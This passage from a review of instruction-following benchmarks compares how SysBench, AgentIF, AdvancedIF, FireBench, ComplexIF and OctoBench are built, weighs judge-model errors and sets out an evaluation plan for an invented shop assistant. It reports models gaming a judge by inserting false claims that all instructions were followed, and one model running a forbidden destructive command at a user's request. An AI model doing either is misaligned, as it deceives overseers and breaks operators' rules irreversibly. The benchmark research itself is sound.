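These tests were offline, so no real customers could argue with the models or change the subject. Claude Sonnet 4 was both the judge and one of the models compared, and it may have rated its own replies too highly. Tripathi and colleagues didn't compare their results with IFEval or IFBench scores, so the study can't show whether those scores would have led to the same choice of models.

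## Changing the test set: sampling, writing or generating the missing instructions

Researchers have tried three ways to fill gaps in a test set: using real instructions, having experts write them, and having a model generate them from real examples. Each changes the mix of instructions, because the builders also select for quality, difficulty or ease of checking.

### Starting from real system prompts

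Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *SysBench* from thousands of system prompts in online logs. They removed duplicates, and 21 trained annotators then picked 500 prompts and edited them so that each had a clear task and a variety of constraints. The constraints cover actions, content, background, role, format and style. Each prompt comes with five user messages. GPT-4o helped to draft some of these messages, and annotators rewrote them all.

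About a fifth of the user messages (549 of 2,500) ask for something the system prompt rules out. Unlike IFEval, they test whether a model follows an operator's rule when a user asks it not to. GPT-4 Turbo scored about 76.5% on both these messages and the rest, but Qwen2-72B fell from 67.4% on the rest to 52.6% on the conflicting ones. The models are old, but a test without conflicts would not show this difference between them. GPT-4o, which was also the judge, kept every relevant rule for an average of only the first 2.7 of the five turns.

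SysBench has no tools. Its annotators chose and edited prompts for variety, so the shares of its constraint types, and probably of its conflicts, reflect their choices as well as the logs.

Qi and colleagues built AgentIF, which covers tools, from the system prompts of 50 agents, 40 from GitHub and 10 from industrial products with about 200 daily users. Its 707 instructions average 1,723 words and 11.9 constraints. By their count, IFEval's prompts average 36 words and 1.5 constraints.

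Only the system prompts in AgentIF are real, though. GPT-4o wrote about 20 user requests for each agent, and people rewrote the ones that passed filtering. Each system prompt appears in about 14 of the 707 instructions, so the sample of what operators write is closer to 50 items than to 707.

In 2025, the best model followed every constraint in only 27.2% of AgentIF's instructions, and almost no model did so for any instruction longer than 6,000 words. Newer models still score much lower on AgentIF than on IFEval. *SEIF* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 scored 89.1% on IFEval and satisfied 66.1% of AgentIF's constraints. The gap would probably be wider if both were scored the same way, because the IFEval figure counts a prompt only if the model satisfies all its constraints, while the AgentIF figure counts each constraint separately.

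To investigate why models break conditional rules, Qi and colleagues took rules that a model had broken and removed the condition, so that the rule always applied. When retested, the model obeyed in more than 30% of cases, which suggests that it had failed to notice that the condition held. In the made-up shop, such a model would know how to hand a customer over to a human but wouldn't recognise "the kettle burned my hand" as an injury. In tasks with tools, the most common errors were using a forbidden tool and skipping a required one.

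AgentIF scores one response to one request, so it can check whether the model asks for the right tool with the right parameters, but not what the model does with what the tool returns.

### Paying experts to write instructions

Logs contain only what people have already asked for, and companies often can't publish them. Experts can write the missing instructions instead. For *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), experts hired through Surge AI wrote 1,645 conversations, each with a rubric of up to 20 yes-or-no criteria for the final reply. Of the conversations, 402 are single requests with at least six instructions, 736 test whether a model remembers earlier turns, and 507 test whether it follows system prompts.

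The set adds several types that IFEval lacks, such as tone, character, audience, conditional rules and revising a document through several versions. The judge model o3-mini grades each reply, which passes only if it meets every criterion. GPT-5 had the highest average score, 77.9%, with 86.9% on the single requests and 72.8% on system prompts. The system-prompt rubrics are longer (9.8 criteria on average, compared with 7.4), but that explains only part of the drop. If GPT-5 had met each criterion as reliably as it did on the single requests, and independently of the others, the longer rubrics would have lowered its score only to about 83%.

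These scores don't show how often models fail in ordinary use. The experts wrote each conversation with a model and kept it only if the model's last reply broke an instruction. This makes the set hard, especially for models that share that model's weaknesses. The experts also avoided prompts that tested other abilities, such as getting facts right. That makes failures easier to interpret, but it would exclude many business rules, since a model can't apply a 30-day refund limit correctly if it gets the delivery date wrong.

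He and colleagues argue that AdvancedIF simulates real interactions better than earlier test sets. Its long conversations and system prompts make this plausible, but the paper doesn't compare the test set's mix of instructions with any logs.

Surge AI has since released ComplexConstraints, with 75 prompts and 1,559 rubric items based on the daily work of people such as restaurant managers and film producers. It includes unstated requirements, such as not scheduling staff to prepare pork if they observe religious dietary rules that forbid it. The best models score under 40%. Surge AI says that leading models have largely mastered the simpler constraints in AdvancedIF. The company sells training data, so it has a commercial interest in harder tests. But few other sets test unstated requirements, and searching logs for explicit constraints would miss them.

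### Generating from real examples, then balancing

The data for IF-RewardBench went through more selection than any of these. Wen and colleagues gathered about 24,600 instructions from real applications and 14 existing benchmarks, including some that models generated from real examples to get more complicated combinations of constraints. They then narrowed these down:

1. Models scored each instruction for quality and complexity, and only high scorers stayed.
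2. Clustering removed near-duplicates, and people removed instructions that were unclear, impossible or too specialised, which left 3,978.
3. Wen and colleagues balanced the set by number and category of constraints, which left 2,459.
4. They had models write eight replies to each instruction and kept those instructions for which people could agree that some replies followed the constraints better than others. This left 842.

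The final set wouldn't match real use even if the original 24,600 had, because the first step removes requests like "make it shorter" and the third deliberately changes the share of each kind of constraint. This suits the set's purpose of testing how well judge models assess each kind, but it makes the set a poor guide to how often each kind occurs.

Balancing a test set changes the share of each kind of instruction, so the overall score needs reweighting before it can be used to estimate performance in a deployment. But a balanced set is better for finding weaknesses. If copyright rules make up 2% of a deployment's constraints, a test set of 1,000 constraints with the same shares would contain only 20 of them. If the model obeyed 16 of those, its true rate could plausibly be between 58% and 92%. With 100 copyright items and 80 passes, the range narrows to between 71% and 87%, and reweighting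 can't recover that precision from 20 items.

Rules that rarely apply but have serious consequences when broken need even more test items. If one conversation in 10,000 mentions an injury, a team would have to sample about three million conversations to find 300 that do, so it can write 300 instead. If the model hands the customer over in all 300, its failure rate on conversations like these is probably below 1%. The team also needs some conversations that only sound as if they involve an injury, such as one where a customer says the delivery time is killing them.

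### Three sets that aim for realism

Zhang, Bei and colleagues (2026), in *FIREBENCH*, set out to test the instructions that businesses give. They name six capabilities and test them with 2,470 items:

| Capability | Items | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Output format | 1,300 | Answer questions or write code in a required format, such as JSON |
| Ordered responses | 200 | Ask a customer for 10 to 15 details in a fixed order |
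| Item ranking | 200 | Return the top rows of a table, sorted as asked |
| Overconfidence | 370 | Decline when it doesn't know or the document doesn't say |
| Required content | 200 | Include certain elements |
| Forbidden content | 200 | Leave certain elements out |

Some of FireBench's categories match what developers ask for. Prompt templates often require a format, forbid something or tell the model not to make up an answer. But format accounts for 53% of FireBench's items, while formatting and style took up only about 12% of the words in the system prompts that Patsakis and colleagues studied. FireBench has no category for tools, which took up the most words in those prompts, or for identity, memory or security. The percentages aren't strictly comparable because one counts items and the other counts words, but this doesn't affect the point about missing categories.

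Zhang and colleagues call their set "representative and realistic, not exhaustive". They built the items from existing benchmarks, generated requirements and simulated conversations, and they publish no count of customers' instructions that would show what the set represents. Several of them work at Fireworks AI, which runs models for businesses, so they may well know what customers ask for.

Changing the weights can also change which model ranks first. FireBench's overall score weights each capability equally and puts DeepSeek V3.1 first with 74.0% and GPT-4.1 third with 70.5%. If each item counted equally, GPT-4.1 would lead with about 76% to DeepSeek's 68%, because GPT-4.1 is much better at formats. A business that mostly needs valid JSON should choose differently from one that needs a model to admit ignorance. GPT-4.1 also judged required and forbidden content, where it scored highest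 or tied for highest, so those two results need checking with another judge.

*COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests both program-checkable and open-ended constraints in conversations, but mostly in separate parts. One part has 1,245 tasks with one to three constraints from IFBench, spread over four to ten user messages. The other has 1,471 tasks with a median of six rubric items, which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote using AdvancedIF's conversations as patterns. About a fifth of these items are simple enough for a program to check.

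To build the checkable part of ComplexIF, Xu and colleagues had a model remove all output requirements from requests in earlier benchmarks. They then added IFBench's constraints and had a model reword them to fit the conversation. The result sounds more natural than a constraint pasted onto the end of a prompt, but it replaces any constraints that came with the request with ones chosen partly for their difficulty. ComplexIF extends IFBench to conversations and AdvancedIF to new topics, but adds hardly any new types of instruction. It has no tool calls, and only the open-ended part has system prompts.

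Models satisfied 37.5% of the individual IFBench constraints on average and 90.6% of the rubric items. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on the checkable tasks, satisfying every constraint in 48.4% of them, and Claude Opus 4.6 did best on the open-ended ones, with 76.5%. The average share of checkable tasks that models passed fell from 33.4% with one constraint to 12.5% with three. Models satisfied constraints from the first message as often as later ones, so the drop came from having more constraints to satisfy, not from forgetting earlier ones.

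Xu and colleagues kept a task only if a strong model satisfied all its constraints in at least one of eight attempts. This removes impossible tasks, but it can favour the model that made the attempts. In the open-ended part, that model was Claude Opus 4.6, which also wrote the tasks, came first on them and was one of the three judges. The other two judges also ranked it first, so its own judging doesn't explain the lead, but the choice of tasks might.

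*OCTOBENCH* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers the instructions that coding agents receive. It has 217 tasks, which were run in three coding products (Claude Code, Kilo and Droid) and scored with 7,098 yes-or-no checks. Every task has checks on the system prompt and the user's request. Of the tasks, 91% also have checks on tool definitions, 73% on reminders that the product inserts without showing the user, 54% on project files such as CLAUDE.md, and 15% on saved memory.

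This test set draws on more sources of instruction than any other discussed here. It also records everything the agent does, so it can detect when an agent breaks a rule but still produces working code. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, passing 85.6% of the checks overall and every check in 28.1% of tasks. Each task has about 33 checks, so if the failures were spread at random, the model would have passed every check in less than 1% of tasks. The failures must therefore be concentrated in some tasks.

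The mix of instructions still differs from that in real projects. People wrote 72 tasks, and a model expanded them to 217. The writers chose rules with a clear yes-or-no answer, and for system prompts they looked for rules that agents often break. In the published figures, 79% of the checks fall under "compliance", which combines format, style and policy. An outside auditor would have to relabel these checks to compare their subjects with those in real instruction files.

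The main set also has no contradictory instructions, although real projects do. Ding and colleagues therefore made a separate set of 32 tasks, each with one conflict. In one scenario, the system prompt forbids a command that can permanently delete work, and the user asks the agent to run it. Six of the eight models always refused, while ChatGLM-4.6 ran it every time. Only a few tasks tested this scenario, so the exact rates are unreliable, but an operator would want to know about even one such failure.

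The next table shows which of these sets cover some features of the shop's deployment.

| | SysBench | AgentIF | AdvancedIF | FireBench | ComplexIF | OctoBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Yes | Yes | Some items | Partly | Some items | Yes |
| Warm tone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Several user messages | Yes | No | Yes | Some items | Yes | Some items |
| Tool rules | No | Yes | Partly | No | No | Yes |
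| Decisions checked against a shop's records | No | No | No | No | No | No |

The shop could combine the instruction conflicts in SysBench with the tool rules in AgentIF, but it would still have to write its own refund cases. Benchmarks for support agents, such as τ-bench, which includes a retail setting, are a better template for those cases.

### The price of using judge models

Programs can't check most of the instructions these sets add, so the scores depend on judge models. To test such judges, Wen and colleagues had people mark which constraints each reply in IF-RewardBench satisfied. They then had judge models do the same and ranked the replies to each instruction by the judges' marks. The best judge, Gemini 3 Pro, reached a Kendall's tau of 0.609 with the ranking based on the human labels, compared with 0.755 for people who hadn't worked on those labels. GPT-5.1 reached 0.525, and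 most open models stayed below 0.4.

The main weakness is spotting violations. Gemini 3 Pro had an F1 score of 0.909 for satisfied constraints and 0.681 for broken ones, while people scored 0.923 and 0.744. The 0.909 is less impressive than it looks, because about three-quarters of the constraints were satisfied, so a judge that always answered "satisfied" would score roughly 0.85.

Judges did best on numbers and format, which a program could often check instead, and fell furthest behind people on style and on situations such as role-play. They also did worse when an instruction had many constraints, the conversation was long, or the reply came from a stronger model. So a team that compares the latest models on constraints a program can't check is relying on judges where they are weakest.

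These errors matter more as models improve. Suppose the shop's assistant breaks the tone rule in 5% of replies, and the judge catches 70% of these but also flags 5% of the good replies. It will flag 8.25% of all replies as breaking the rule, and more than half of those will be good.

As with InFoBench, scores depend on the choice of judge. When Xu and colleagues had three judges score the same replies, a model's score varied by an average of 7.1 points. Pairs of judges agreed on 93% to 94% of items, but their kappa was only 0.53 to 0.64. Even so, all three ranked the 14 models in almost the same order.

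Models can also learn to fool a judge during training. He et al. found that models rewarded by a judge began adding claims such as "all instructions are followed" to their replies. The researchers fixed this by adding two criteria to every rubric, requiring that the reply contain no odd self-assessment and that it not break off early.

Several methods reduce judge errors:

- **Rubrics.** A judge that assesses one constraint at a time does better than one that compares whole replies. In IF-RewardBench, this raised GLM-4.6's tau from 0.270 to 0.422.
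- **Repeated judging.** Taking the majority of seven verdicts raised GLM-4.6's tau further, to 0.484, but barely helped Qwen3-32B. Voting removes random slips, but not a misunderstanding that the judge repeats every time.
- **Training the judge.** He and colleagues trained Llama 4 Maverick on experts' verdicts, which raised its F1 score from 0.515 to 0.728. That is about the same as o3-mini's 0.723, so training made a weak judge usable but didn't make it better than a good one.
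- **Mixed checking.** As in AgentIF, a program checks what it can, and the judge assesses only the rest.
- **Logged tool calls.** With a tool log, a program can check rules like the shop's order look-up without a judge.

Evaluating models from logs can still require judges. Ding and colleagues shortened long tool outputs to make judging more consistent, then had three judge models read the logs. They tried to keep the relevant evidence, but the judges would miss any violation that appeared only in the removed text.

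### A working order for a team with its own logs

A company that runs an assistant can do better than any public set, because it has the system prompt, the conversations and the tool logs. It could work in this order:

1. **Remove private data.** Wen and colleagues used only conversations whose users had allowed research, and removed identifying details. Details that a rule depends on need replacing rather than deleting. If the shop moves all the dates in a conversation by the same number of days, the 30-day refund limit still works.
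2. **Separate users' instructions from operators'.** Label the system prompt once for each version, and the users' messages from a random sample of conversations. Record how often each operator rule applies, because the prompt alone doesn't show this.
3. **Sample by type.** Use the random sample to estimate the share of each type, then draw enough items of each to measure a pass rate. Keep the earlier messages and tool results that an item depends on.
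4. **Add high-stakes rules.** Ask support, legal and safety staff which failures would be worst. Search the logs for those cases, and have experts write more if there are too few.
5. **Hold some items back.** Keep them away from anyone who trains the model or edits the system prompt. Hold back whole conversations, and for customers who write often, all their conversations, so that near-copies don't end up on both sides.
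6. **Publish the shares.** Report each type's share of the test and of the logs, its pass rate, the dates of the sample and the judge. A company that can't release its items can usually still release these figures.
7. **Repeat when prompts change.** A new refund policy needs new items at once. New tools or a new group of customers call for a fresh sample, because they change what people ask for.

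The shop might divide 400 items as follows. All the figures are invented, and the deployment shares are based on how often each kind of rule applies.

| Type | Deployment share | Items in a proportional test | Items in the shop's test | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | 20% | 80 | 70 | 95% |
| Length and layout | 20% | 80 | 70 | 95% |
| Order look-ups | 25% | 100 | 80 | 90% |
| Refund rules | 35% | 140 | 100 | 80% |
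| Injury hand-over | 0.01% | 0 | 80 | 60% |

The model passes 83% of the shop's items, or 88.5% when they are weighted by deployment share. The weighted score is the better estimate of how often the model will obey a rule in use, but injuries are so rare that they barely affect it. Only the last row shows that the model fails to hand over two in five injured customers, which the shop should fix before launch even if it is happy with 88.5%.
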